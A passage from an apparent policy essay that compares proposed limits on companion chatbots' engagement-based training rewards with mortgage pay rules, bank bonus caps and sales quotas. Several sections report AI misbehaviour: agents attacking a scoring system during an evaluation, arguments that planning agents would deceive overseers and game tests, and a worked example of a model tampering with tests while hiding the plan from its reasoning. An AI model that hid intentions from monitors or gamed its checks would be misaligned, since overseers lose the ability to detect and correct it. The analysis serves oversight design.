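The scope of the laws is also uncertain. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* warns that an ordinary chatbot meant to build brand loyalty may fall into the "companion" category. The Chinese shutdowns are some evidence for the objection, since the platforms faced a vague term and removed far more than it clearly required.

Reason Foundation recommended concrete, testable duties, such as telling users that the chatbot is not human, and a defence for operators who had carried them out in good faith. But its draft defence excluded section 4(b) and (c), which in the enacted text cover sexual content and manipulative techniques. The defence would therefore not have protected operators from the vague terms the foundation had complained about.

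One reply to the objection is that the lists supply much of the missing content. A company doesn't need a theory of manipulation to test whether its chatbot asks for gifts to keep the friendship going or feigns loneliness when a child says goodbye. Legislators can also define a term more precisely after complaints. When industry groups opposed AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, they called "disordered eating" subjective. SB 1119 now ties the phrase to widely adopted clinical standards. OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119, which suggests that at least one large developer thought it could comply.

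The phrase "reasonable measures" also helps because a company can show compliance by testing the chatbot, correcting the problems it finds and continuing to monitor it, even if its record isn't perfect. However, the phrase is itself a standard, so the first companies to rely on it will have to guess how much testing a court expects.

Lists have the same weakness as the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where blocking one deception led to another. A company that blocks the listed replies but keeps b at 0.2 should expect a similar result, because training still favours any unlisted reply that holds the child's attention. Washington's open list and China's general ban cover such replies, but both have the vagueness that critics object to.

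A court could reduce this problem by asking what counts as reasonable. Setting b to zero would make unfinished stories much rarer, and the company would lose only the extra use. If a company had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations and then bought a filter to catch the worst results, a judge might well decide that it had skipped the obvious measure. The American statutes could then affect the reward function without mentioning it, though only for replies they already cover.

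### A ban on long-term planning agents

The most sweeping proposal would forbid a kind of AI system whatever its purpose. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as a system designed to make plans and to prefer one plan over another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period.

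Proponents of these laws argue that if people can withhold the reward from a system that maximises it over the long run, the system stands to gain by making sure that they cannot, for instance by deceiving them. This holds for harmless goals as well as harmful ones, so a list of forbidden goals would not help. The proponents argue that testing would not help either, because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They therefore want the law to apply before anyone builds such a system.

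The attack on Hugging Face lends some support to the first step, because OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to learn how a scoring system worked. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so tests can evidently reveal some such behaviour in present systems. Cohen and his co-authors are concerned with more capable systems, for which there is no direct evidence either way.

The hard part is defining the forbidden class. A statute could cap the discount factor γ, which determines how much a distant reward counts, but that would not be enough to rule out long-term objectives. If each reply is one step, a reward 50 replies away keeps about 0.5 per cent of its value when γ is 0.9 and about 95 per cent when γ is 0.999. However, a company could set γ to zero and use a reward model that predicts, from each reply, whether the user will still be a subscriber next year. Training would then favour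 replies that seemed likely to keep the user subscribed for a year, even though each reward arrived immediately.

A definition based on what the system is designed to do would cover that case. It might also cover a program that few people consider dangerous, such as a simple one that picks discount offers to keep customers from cancelling. A regulator has to use the words "sufficiently capable" to separate the two cases before the system exists. The computing power a developer plans to use is an obvious proxy for capability, but any threshold would become outdated as developers learned to get the same capability from less computing power.

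A system can also learn a goal its designers did not intend, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin. A system trained on short tasks might learn a goal that extends beyond them, and a ban on designing long-term planners would not clearly cover that system.

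## Rules on what may enter the reward: loan officers' pay and investment software

A legislature can forbid certain information from counting towards an AI system's reward without regulating the system's aim. The most precise legal model for this is a federal rule on people's pay, which since April 2011 has barred American lenders from paying a loan officer or mortgage broker more because the borrower accepted a higher interest rate. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rule, Congress put a similar ban into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) revised the rule in 2013. It is now section 1026.36(d) of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

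### What a higher rate used to earn

Before the rule, a lender had a minimum rate for each loan. If the broker got the borrower to sign at a higher rate, the lender usually paid the broker the present value of the difference, called a yield spread premium. Suppose a lender would accept 6 per cent on a 30-year loan of $300,000 and pays the broker $3,000 if the borrower signs at 6.5 per cent. The borrower then pays about $98 more each month for as long as she keeps the loan, which adds up to more than $3,000 within three years. The broker's pay has the same form as the companion chatbot's reward, R, because both combine a reward for doing the job with a premium for each step against the customer's interests.

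The premium had a legitimate use, because a borrower short of cash could accept a higher rate and have the lender cover her closing costs. But the Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2010) concluded that most borrowers could not make sure the money was used that way. To do so, a borrower needed to know the lowest rate the lender would take, and many did not know the premium existed. In a 2003 survey of older people who had refinanced, most said they had relied "a lot" on their broker or loan officer to find the best mortgage.

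The Board first proposed a disclosure rule in 2008. It would have required the broker and borrower to agree on the broker's pay in writing, with a warning that payments from the lender could influence the broker's advice. When researchers tested the draft, readers often concluded, not necessarily correctly, that brokers cost more than lenders. Many also still believed that a broker would serve their best interests. The Board withdrew the proposal and turned to regulating the pay itself.

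The rule covers lenders' employees as well as brokers, calling both "loan originators", because employees could also raise rates for their own gain. The CFPB's *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)*, the notice that accompanied the 2013 revision, cites the Federal Reserve's $85 million fine against Wells Fargo in 2011 as an example. The fine concerned allegations that staff at a subsidiary had steered people who might have qualified for ordinary loans into more expensive subprime ones, and had falsified incomes on applications.

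### What may count towards pay

The rule forbids pay based on a "term of a transaction", which means any right or obligation of the parties to the loan. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.36*, its official interpretation, names the interest rate, the type of property and the existence of a penalty for early repayment. It also lists what a lender may still pay for:

- a fixed sum for each loan
- hours worked
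- the total volume of loans
- how the originator's loans perform over the long term
- the share of applications that end in a loan
- the quality of the paperwork
- whether the customer is new or existing

A loan originator paid by the factors on this list no longer gains from giving a borrower a worse rate, but she still gains from closing loans quickly. The multitask model would predict that she neglects work she isn't paid for, such as explaining the loan.

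The test is whether a loan officer's pay would have been different if a term of the loan had been different. A regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to reward high rates. If the lender follows a written pay policy, the regulator can apply the test by reading the policy. Otherwise, the regulator can compare loan terms with payments to loan officers.

This test works even better for reward functions than for pay, because an inspector can run a scoring program twice, changing only one input. With b at 0.2, a reply rated 8 scores 10 if it leads to 10 minutes of use and 14 if it leads to 30. The reward therefore depends on minutes of use, whatever the company intended.

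As an exception, an originator may earn a fixed percentage of the loan amount, for example 1 per cent with a minimum of $1,000 and a maximum of $5,000. Consumer advocates objected that this would encourage originators to push larger loans. The Board replied that a home buyer is unlikely to accept a larger loan than she needs, and that lenders limit loans in relation to income and the value of the home. It did forbid percentages that change with the size of the loan, because a lender could otherwise attach early-repayment penalties to loans in some size bands and pay originators more for those loans. A borrower would hardly question a small change in the loan amount that moved her into another band.

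Pay based on the lender's mortgage profits is generally forbidden too, since higher rates raise profits. The exception is a bonus of up to 10 per cent of the originator's total pay, as long as it does not depend on the terms of her own loans. Legislators could not easily apply this cap to a chatbot's reward. Salary and bonus are both in dollars, so 10 per cent has a fixed meaning. But a reward model's score has no natural zero, so the company could change the percentage by adding the same number to every score, without changing the training.

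Two other features would be easier to copy. The ban applies to payments from anyone, including an investor who later buys the loan, and it treats affiliated companies as one. A similar clause for chatbots would cover a company that bought a reward model from a contractor who had trained it on minutes of use. Lenders must also keep records. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, the 2010 rule required them to keep the pay agreement in force on the day the rate was set and a record of what they paid. The CFPB later extended the retention period from two years to three and applied the requirement to brokers as well.

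The lender itself may still charge a higher rate and keep the profit. For the chatbot, this would be like setting b to zero while the company still charged by the minute. The lender may also revise an originator's pay from time to time, say from $3,000 to $3,250 per loan after a good half-year, as long as the revision doesn't make pay depend on loan terms. A law on chatbots would need a similar limit on revisions to stop a company from choosing between finished versions by engagement, as Meta did.

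Excluding an input from each lender's payments leaves a gap, because a broker deals with several lenders, and one may pay a higher flat fee than another. The rule therefore also forbids originators from steering borrowers towards a loan because it pays the originator more, unless that loan is in the borrower's interest. In the CFPB's example, a borrower qualifies for a 7 per cent loan from one lender, but the broker directs her to a 7.5 per cent loan from another that pays him more. He violates the rule unless the 7.5 per cent loan has some advantage for her, such as lower upfront charges.

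### The test for a proxy

A lender forbidden to pay for high rates could pay for something that goes along with them. The rule therefore also forbids pay based on a proxy. A factor is a proxy if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It consistently varies with a term of the loan over a significant number of transactions.
2. The originator can, directly or indirectly, add, drop or change it when arranging the loan.

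In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender keeps some loans and sells the rest to investors. It keeps only five-year, fixed-rate loans that end with a balloon payment of the whole remaining balance. The loans it sells typically run for 30 years at a higher fixed rate. The lender pays its loan officers a higher commission on the loans it keeps.

Whether the lender keeps a loan is not a term of the loan, but it consistently goes with a particular length and a lower rate, which meets the first condition. The originator can also change it by advising the borrower to take the five-year loan, which meets the second. The commission is therefore illegal, whether or not the favoured loan is worse for the borrower. Here the commission steers borrowers towards a lower rate, although some of them may be unable to pay the balance after five years.

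In another example, a company pays higher commissions on loans for homes in State A than in State B, and loans in State A have substantially higher rates. This meets the first condition, but the originator cannot move the house, so its location is not a proxy and the pay difference is legal. An originator might still prefer to look for customers in State A, but she gains nothing by giving any of them a worse loan.

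The second condition, that the originator can change the factor, has a close parallel in training. Suppose a company adds 5 points to every reply its chatbot gives to people on tablets, who tend to talk for longer. With the bonus added to its rating, reply A, the sensible suggestion, scores 13, and reply B, the unfinished story, scores 11. The gap is still 2 points, so under the earlier assumptions B's share stays at 27 per cent. A bonus that the chatbot's replies cannot influence does not change which replies training favours. The second condition allows such harmless bonuses, while a ban on anything correlated with a loan term would prohibit them.

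### Minutes and return visits

Suppose a statute forbids companies to base a chatbot's reward on minutes of use or on a proxy for them. The statute directly bans the term b × minutes, so the proxy test is unnecessary. A company might instead reward return visits, for example by giving a point for each of the next seven days on which the user opens the app.

Return visits clearly meet the second condition, because replies can change whether people come back. Chai raised retention just by choosing which drafted reply users saw.

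Whether the first condition is met depends on how the statute counts minutes. A user who talks for 10 minutes every day has shorter conversations than one who talks for an hour once a week, but uses the app more over the week (70 minutes compared with 60). Return visits will probably vary consistently with minutes per week, because every visit adds some, but they may not vary consistently with minutes per conversation. Of Chai's two reward models, the one that improved retention more produced the smaller increase in conversation length. A company could therefore argue that return visits are not a proxy for long conversations, and it might be right. A statute that counted minutes per week would rule out this argument.

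The table applies the test to several inputs, with minutes per week as the forbidden quantity.

| Input to the reward | Varies consistently with weekly minutes? | Can the chatbot change it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per week | It is the forbidden quantity | Yes | Forbidden outright |
| Return visits | Probably | Yes | Proxy |
| Predicted chance that the user replies again | Probably | Yes | Proxy |
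| Type of device | Perhaps | No | Not a proxy |
| Annotators' ratings of bedtime stories | Perhaps, since good stories take longer | Yes | Possibly a proxy |

The last row shows a danger in copying the test. In an app used mostly for bedtime stories, honest ratings could meet both conditions, and the statute would then forbid the company to reward quality. The mortgage rule avoids most such problems by listing permitted factors. A chatbot statute would need a list too, which might include ratings from paid annotators told to ignore length. Someone would have to check those instructions, because Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

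The CFPB does not quantify "consistently" or "a significant number", so a lender with a borderline factor has to guess. A chatbot company has millions of conversations to analyse, so it could determine whether the first condition is met with much more confidence, if the statute specified how strong the connection had to be. It could test the second condition by showing users different replies at random.

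If the statute instead forbade rewarding emotional dependence, minutes would become the suspected proxy. The chatbot can change them, but the regulator would also have to show that they vary consistently with dependence, and they might not, since someone might talk to a chatbot for an hour a day to practise Spanish. Nobody records a user's dependence the way a contract records a loan's interest rate, so the regulator would need an agreed way to measure it before applying the first condition. The technique therefore works best when companies already record the forbidden quantity.

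### Effects of the mortgage rule and the campaign to change it

Evidence on whether the rule lowered borrowers' costs is thin, and much of the public argument comes from interested parties. In September 2011, five months after the rule took effect, the National Association of Mortgage Brokers, which was asking the CFPB to rescind it, said borrowers had seen a "dramatic increase in costs", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Brokers Call on CFPB to Yank Loan Originator Compensation Rule* (2011). Studies the Board considered beforehand had mixed results on whether borrowers paid more or less when they used a broker. They compared brokers with lenders, so they could not show what would happen once neither could earn more from a higher rate.

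Industry groups had also predicted that the rule would drive small brokers out of business and make credit more expensive. Lenders' associations argued that lenders' employees should be exempt because lenders face closer supervision and care about their reputations. The Board refused because employees had the same power over prices as brokers and any exemption would invite evasion.

The main complaint today is that the rule generally prevents originators from taking less pay to fund a discount. Suppose an originator is due $3,000 on a loan and the borrower finds a better rate elsewhere. The originator would give up $1,000 to help match it, but the rule generally forbids her pay to fall when the loan's terms change, so the lender can match the rate only out of its own share. The rule does allow an originator to take less pay to cover an unforeseen rise in closing costs, such as the fee for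 extending a rate guarantee after a legal problem delays the sale.

The ban on discounts has the same rationale as the exclusion. If the originator could accept lower pay to fund a discount, she would earn $2,000 from a borrower who shops around and $3,000 from one who does not, so her pay would again depend on the rate. Critics answer that the borrower who shops around would get a cheaper loan. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how many borrowers compare offers. Judging by the Board's interviews, many shop very little, which favours the ban, but the interviews were not designed to measure the effect of discounts.

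The CFPB has been considering changes to the rule since at least spring 2025, when its agenda raised the possibility of rescinding parts of it, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The July 2026 agenda lists a review of the rule as a long-term action and mentions its "limiting effects on price competition". President Trump's executive order on mortgage credit, signed in March, does not mention originators' pay, but a CFPB adviser said in June that the agency was not ignoring the subject, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026).

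On 10 August, the Community Home Lenders of America asked the CFPB to limit its rule on loan officers' pay to payments between separate companies, which would leave lenders free to set their own employees' pay. National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Uses Trump Mortgage Order To Renew Push For LO Comp Reform* (2026) reports the group's argument that the rule discourages small mortgages and price cuts. Brokers' advocates, who also want reforms, had warned the year before that removing all the restrictions could revive steering. A similar exemption would defeat a law on reward functions, because a company that trains its own chatbot rewards it in-house.

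The rule was still in force in mid-October. Sexton (2026), in *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*, reports that the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association told its annual convention that the rule "isn't long for this world". Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises lenders, told Sexton that some firms seem to be ignoring it already and that no one is stopping them. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits Becker's formula, under which even a precise exclusion deters little if the chance of a sanction is close to zero.

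### The SEC's plan for investment software

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed applying a similar idea to software in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers*, partly out of concern about trading apps that prompt people to trade more often. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes, if a firm used it in dealing with investors. While the mortgage rule excludes named inputs, the SEC's proposal treated any consideration of the firm's own interest as a conflict and set out what the firm had to do next.

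Suppose an app ranks funds for a client by this score:

score = fit + c × the firm's revenue in dollars.

Fund X scores 8 for fit with the client's needs and earns the firm $10. Fund Y scores 7 for fit and earns the firm $40. The firm has set c at 0.05, so X's total is 8.5 and Y's is 9, and the app recommends Y.

The firm would first have had to examine the software, and test it before use and periodically afterwards, to find any conflicts of interest, such as the revenue term. It would then have had to decide whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the client's. The revenue term does, because the worse fund would not come first without it. Finally, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the conflict's effect. Setting c to zero eliminates it. Using revenue only to choose between funds that fit the client equally well might neutralise it. Telling the client about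 the conflict would not have been enough.

Lowering c would be riskier. At 0.02, X scores 8.2 and Y 7.8, so the app recommends the better fund. But a third fund with a fit of 7.5 and revenue of $40 would score 8.3 and beat X. The firm could not rely on a test of one pair of funds, and it would have to repeat its tests as funds and fees changed. A firm using a complex model might not be able to tell whether its own interest had affected the result, but the SEC said this would be no excuse.

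Industry critics objected that the definition would cover ordinary tools, including spreadsheets. The SEC's own examples of covered tools had included a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to recommend how clients should divide their money. The SEC replied that a simple tool would need only a simple check, such as looking for a formula that gives weight to the firm's revenue.

The reply is partly right. A harmful ranking can come from a spreadsheet as easily as from a neural network, and the duty to change the software applied only where the firm's interest came first. But firms would have had to examine every covered tool and keep records of what they found, even though most of the tools were harmless. Lenders avoid much of this work because the mortgage rule lists the forbidden inputs. The SEC could have kept its broad definition of technology and listed a few forbidden inputs, such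 as the firm's revenue from a product or the number of trades a client makes. Firms would have found that easier to follow, but they could have switched to unlisted inputs, so the SEC would also have needed a proxy test.

The SEC, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with thirteen others, and said that any future action would begin with a new proposal. The plan never took effect, so it provides no evidence of whether firms could have carried out the procedure or whether investors would have benefited. American investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, but that duty often lets them handle a conflict of interest by disclosing it and obtaining the client's consent.

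### Keeping written reasoning out of the grade

AI developers have also adopted an exclusion voluntarily. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not give this reasoning to the automated graders it uses in training, which score the model's final output.

The purpose is to keep the model's reasoning useful as evidence. Suppose a model earns 6 points for an honest attempt at a programming task, or 10 for tampering with the test that checks its program. The company considers deducting 8 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions tampering.

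| What the model does | Score if the grader sees only the result | Score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Tampers, and mentions it in its reasoning | 10 | 2 |
| Tampers, and does not mention it | 10 | 10 |

With the deduction, the model scores best by tampering without mentioning it. Without it, training still favours tampering but gives the model no reason to leave the plan out of its reasoning, so a separate monitor may spot the plan and the company can then repair the test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern in an experiment at OpenAI. When the researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

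Written reasoning is excluded from the reward because rewarding it would make it unreliable as a source of information, whereas minutes of use are excluded because rewarding them would harm users directly. Investigators already use written reasoning, as METR did when it examined the agents' reasoning after the attack on Hugging Face. But the exclusion does not guarantee honest reasoning, since Williams and colleagues found models whose reasoning justified harmful replies as good for the user.

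As stated, the practice is also narrower than the mortgage rule, because it has no proxy test. A grader given only the answer still rewards whatever reasoning led to it. If the grader marks down answers that sound suspicious, the model may learn to avoid suspicious wording in its reasoning as well as its answers. The statement concerns automated graders, so it does not appear to prevent staff from reading the reasoning when they select training examples or choose between finished versions.

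Outsiders can't confirm the practice by talking to the model. They often see only a summary of its reasoning, and a model might reason candidly even if its graders had read the reasoning, provided they seldom marked it down. An auditor with access to the grading program could check more directly by adapting the CFPB's question about pay. The auditor would keep an answer the same, replace the reasoning behind it, and see whether the score changes. This would test only the program in use that day. To cover months of training, OpenAI would have to keep each version of its graders and the text each one received, as lenders have to keep the pay agreement that was in force when they set the rate.

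## Limits on bonuses and quotas, and what followed

The mortgage rule controls what a loan officer's pay may depend on. Other laws limit how large an incentive may be or how soon an employer may pay it. Most concern bankers, because many legislators blamed the financial crisis of 2007–2008 partly on bonuses that rewarded one year's profits and ignored later losses.

### Caps, deferral and clawback

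European law first regulated the timing of bank bonuses. A 2010 directive requires significant banks to defer at least 40 per cent of a risk taker's bonus for at least three years and to grant at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. If losses or misconduct come to light, the bank can cancel a deferred bonus (malus) or demand back money it has already paid (clawback).

A second directive capped bonuses from January 2014 at 100 per cent of fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agree. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, point out that this does not limit the level of pay. A bank under the 100 per cent limit can offer any bonus it likes if it also offers a salary at least as large.

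The cap would be easy to evade if banks could rename bonuses as salary. The European Banking Authority therefore counts pay as fixed only if, among other things, it is permanent, set in advance and impossible to revoke. A supervisor can check this from the contract without investigating the bank's motives.

Suppose an executive has a salary of €1 million and a maximum bonus of €4 million, and on average earns half the maximum. Her ratio is 400 per cent, so under the 200 per cent limit the bank has to change her contract. It has three basic options:

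| Contract (€ million) | Salary | Maximum bonus | Average total | Worst year | Best year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cut the bonus | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Raise the salary | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Do some of each | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The last contract costs the bank the same on average and gives the executive no reason to leave. It also pays her 50% more in a year when everything goes wrong.

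### What European banks did about the cap

Colonnello and colleagues collected the contracts of executives at 45 banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. They compared 24 executives at nine banks, whose maximum bonuses exceeded 200 per cent of salary in 2013, with executives whose contracts already complied with the cap. Banks mostly raised fixed pay to make up for lower bonuses. The affected executives' average fixed pay rose from €1.56 million to €2.44 million, while their average bonus fell from €2.49 million to €1.70 million. Their average combined pay was €4.05 million before the cap and €4.14 million after it.

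The industry had warned that its best people would leave, but the best-paid and most experienced executives were no more likely to go than before. Yearly departures among all the affected executives rose from 3 to 19 per cent, while those among the others rose from 8 to 11 per cent. The affected group was small, with only two departures before the cap and eleven after it. The increase came mainly from chief executives of poorly performing banks, and Colonnello and colleagues suspect that boards became quicker to dismiss weak chief executives.

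The cap was meant to reduce risk, but the study found no sign that it did. The price of insurance against default rose at the affected banks relative to the others. So did beta, which measures how strongly a bank's shares move with the market, and two of three measures of exposure to a wider crisis. One explanation is that a higher salary works like insurance and makes a cautious executive more willing to take risks. Koetter takes this view in *Study on Europe's top bankers* and wants the cap abolished.

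That recommendation goes further than the evidence. The affected banks were larger and paid more than other banks, and new capital rules and the European debt crisis hit banks in the same years. In its summary, the final version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), claims only that risk did not fall, and describes even the evidence for that as suggestive.

Colonnello and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that shareholders can get round a cap without changing salaries, by concentrating the capped bonus on a narrow range of results so that each extra bit of profit within the range earns more. The same method would work on a chatbot. Suppose a law limited the reward for minutes of use to 4 points per reply. With b at 0.2, reply A, the sensible suggestion, would earn 2 points for its 10 minutes, and reply B, the unfinished story, would earn 4 for its 30 minutes instead of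 6, so both would score 10 in total. The company could then count only the minutes after the tenth. A would earn nothing for minutes and B would still earn 4, which would restore B's old lead of two points.

The insurance effect has no such counterpart, because a chatbot cannot spend a salary in a bad year or resign if the salary is too low, as an executive can. A company could also meet a ratio cap on a reward function, like the mortgage rule's 10 per cent limit, by adding the same amount to every score, without having to pay higher salaries.

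### Making bankers wait

The evidence for deferring bonuses is slightly better. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied the UK's 2010 Remuneration Code, which deferred bonuses and tied them to later performance. After 2010, measures of systemic risk rose less at British banks than at other British companies. Bank chief executives also left voluntarily more often than those of other companies.

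An early version of the study used data on 2,470 executives at 532 British companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* (2016). It found that affected banks' shares rose 5 per cent in the three days around the announcement of the stricter code, but shares fell 2 per cent at companies affected by the later EU cap. Investors apparently expected deferral to do more good than harm, though a three-day price movement is weak evidence of whether banks became safer.

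De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Deregulating Banker Pay* that the lower rise in systemic risk disappears when the comparison is with banks in the EU or the United States. The EU comparison does little to weaken the finding, because EU banks came under similar deferral rules in 2011, but the US comparison is harder to explain away.

In the theoretical model in Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, moderate deferral reliably makes managers work harder at controlling risk only if they have good enough job offers elsewhere, and strict deferral always backfires.

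A chatbot company could imitate bonus deferral by scoring each reply on how the user feels about it a week later. No one would be waiting for pay, as a banker does, and the chatbot has no other job offers, so Hoffmann and colleagues' condition has no obvious equivalent. The delay would still give the company better information, provided it chooses a later measure that reflects the user's welfare. Whether the user still subscribes would be a poor measure of that.

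### The UK removes the cap

The British government announced in September 2022 that it would abolish the bonus cap. The two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), removed it on 31 October 2023. The FCA's *PS23/15* (2023) gives the growth of fixed pay as one reason. Deferral and clawback apply to bonuses but not to salary, so the cap weakened both tools when banks moved pay into salary.

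Banks still have to set their own appropriate ratio, and PRA guidance lists factors to consider. WTW's *The Prudential Regulation Authority shake-up and the quest for talent* (2025) reports that deferral, payment in shares, malus and clawback also remain in place. Barclays told its senior bankers in 2024 that they could now earn bonuses of up to ten times salary.

The cap's removal is in one respect a better test than its introduction. Before 2014, average bonuses at EU banks outside the UK were already well below 100 per cent of fixed pay, so the cap changed little for most of them. At British banks, it cut the average from about 200 per cent for senior staff and 260 per cent for others to below 100 per cent. De Angelis and colleagues therefore compared British banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap, from 2021 to 2025.

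Relative to their EU counterparts, top managers at British banks received 32 per cent more in bonuses and 15 per cent less in fixed pay, and their total pay rose by 19 per cent. After nearly ten years under the cap, the banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 returned to them most strongly. Pay for less senior risk takers changed little. Banks evidently found it hard to reverse the salary increases they had granted to comply with the cap. De Angelis and colleagues quote a senior dealmaker who said that "fixed allowances have been good to us."

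Removing the cap had mixed effects on risk. The price of insurance against default did not rise significantly, although it began to drift upwards in 2025, and the risk of extreme losses on the shares did not change. But the shares' beta, which measures their sensitivity to market movements, rose by 0.2 to 0.3, or 15 to 22 per cent of its average, and British banks borrowed more relative to their assets. There was no measurable gain for shareholders. De Angelis and colleagues suggest that the cap had restrained all banks at once from bidding for each other's staff, and that removing it restarted the bidding.

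These results come from only a few British banks (six for share prices and eight for pay), and the government's first announcement came in a budget that threw British markets into turmoil. The earlier study found that beta rose at the most affected banks when the EU imposed the cap, while here it rose at British banks when the UK removed the cap. The increases could have different causes, but together the studies give a legislator little basis for predicting how a limit on bonuses will affect risk, although their findings on pay are much more consistent.

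The bidding argument is relevant to chatbots because a company that stops rewarding its model for the minutes users spend chatting may lose users to a rival that continues. A law removes that risk only if it binds every serious competitor. London's banks never felt that the bonus cap covered all of theirs, since New York and Singapore had no cap.

### An American rule that six agencies never finished

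Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave six agencies until 21 April 2011 to write a joint rule against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies have still not issued the rule. *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that some agency leaders want general principles and others want specific, stricter requirements.

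In May 2024 three agencies revived a proposal from 2016, and a fourth was expected to follow. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, and the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) conceded that the plan would not advance without them (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, had told Congress in March that he wanted to "understand the problem we're solving", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Under new leadership, the FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and later that year the rule moved to the agencies' long-term agenda (*Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). The SEC told GAO in December that it could not act alone, and the Federal Reserve had nothing to report in March 2026.

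GAO's figures give some reason to ask Powell's question. At three banks that failed in early 2023, a median of 86 per cent of executives' pay depended on performance, compared with 83 per cent at similar banks that survived. One of the failed banks paid bonuses on the day it collapsed, which is hard to defend but cannot have caused the collapse. Supervisors can also act without the rule. They examined executive pay at 15 large banks between 2017 and 2022 and raised concerns at eight institutions.

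Congress gave each of six agencies a veto over the rule and set no consequence for missing the deadline. A statute on reward functions could stall in the same way if it required several regulators, such as those for consumer protection, health and communications, to write the rules jointly.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Bankers' bonuses reward profit, but Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff quotas for the number of products they sold. Its managers wanted each household to hold eight products, and employees who missed their quotas risked losing their jobs. Thousands of employees opened accounts and cards that customers had not asked for. Some briefly moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look genuine.

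The Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in 2015, after the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal agencies, including the CFPB. According to the CFPB's order, employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people.

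No law forbade the quotas. The CFPB relied on a general ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, and said in its order that employees had broken the ban because of the sales goals and bonuses. Each false account had left a record, such as a deposit moved in and immediately back out, and the customer could say whether she had wanted the account. The bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that misconduct had increased as the goals became harder to meet. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations and admitted that it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic goals.

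The 2016 penalty equaled about three days of the bank's profit that year. Other remedies probably mattered more. The bank abolished product sales goals for branch staff, and its board cancelled or took back more than $130 million in pay from the former chief executive and the former head of the branch business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. That limit stayed in place until June 2025. Unlike a single fine, a growth limit costs a bank more the longer it takes to comply.

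The false accounts resemble reward hacking, but the employees knew they were cheating, and most did it to keep their wages. Some refused, some called the bank's ethics line and some talked to reporters, which is how outsiders learned of the quotas. A chatbot trained on a bad reward will not complain to anyone. The harm is also harder to spot in a chatbot's records because an extra half-hour of conversation, unlike a false account, is real.

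### Quotas set by software

Warehouses and delivery companies often let software decide how fast people should work. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 at warehouses across the state. They must tell each worker in writing how many tasks a quota requires, how long she has to do them, and what may happen if she misses the quota. She does not have to meet a quota that prevents her from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. If she believes a quota has prevented her from doing any of these, she can demand 90 days of her own speed data.

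In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas, because it assessed workers over time and in comparison with their colleagues. The Commissioner considered this kind of comparison exactly what the law was meant to prevent.

Her view makes sense. If software flags the slowest 5% of workers, everyone has to keep ahead of that group, even though no one has announced a number. Developers often train chatbots on comparisons too, so a ban on rewarding chatbots for minutes of conversation would also have to stop companies from ranking replies by how long they keep people talking.

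The fines, which were for missing written notices, show that a duty to disclose a quota can be enforced, since an inspector can ask for the notice and a worker can say whether she received it. But they are not evidence that anyone worked more slowly or suffered fewer injuries, and an employer can comply with this part of the law by giving workers accurate notice of a harsh quota.

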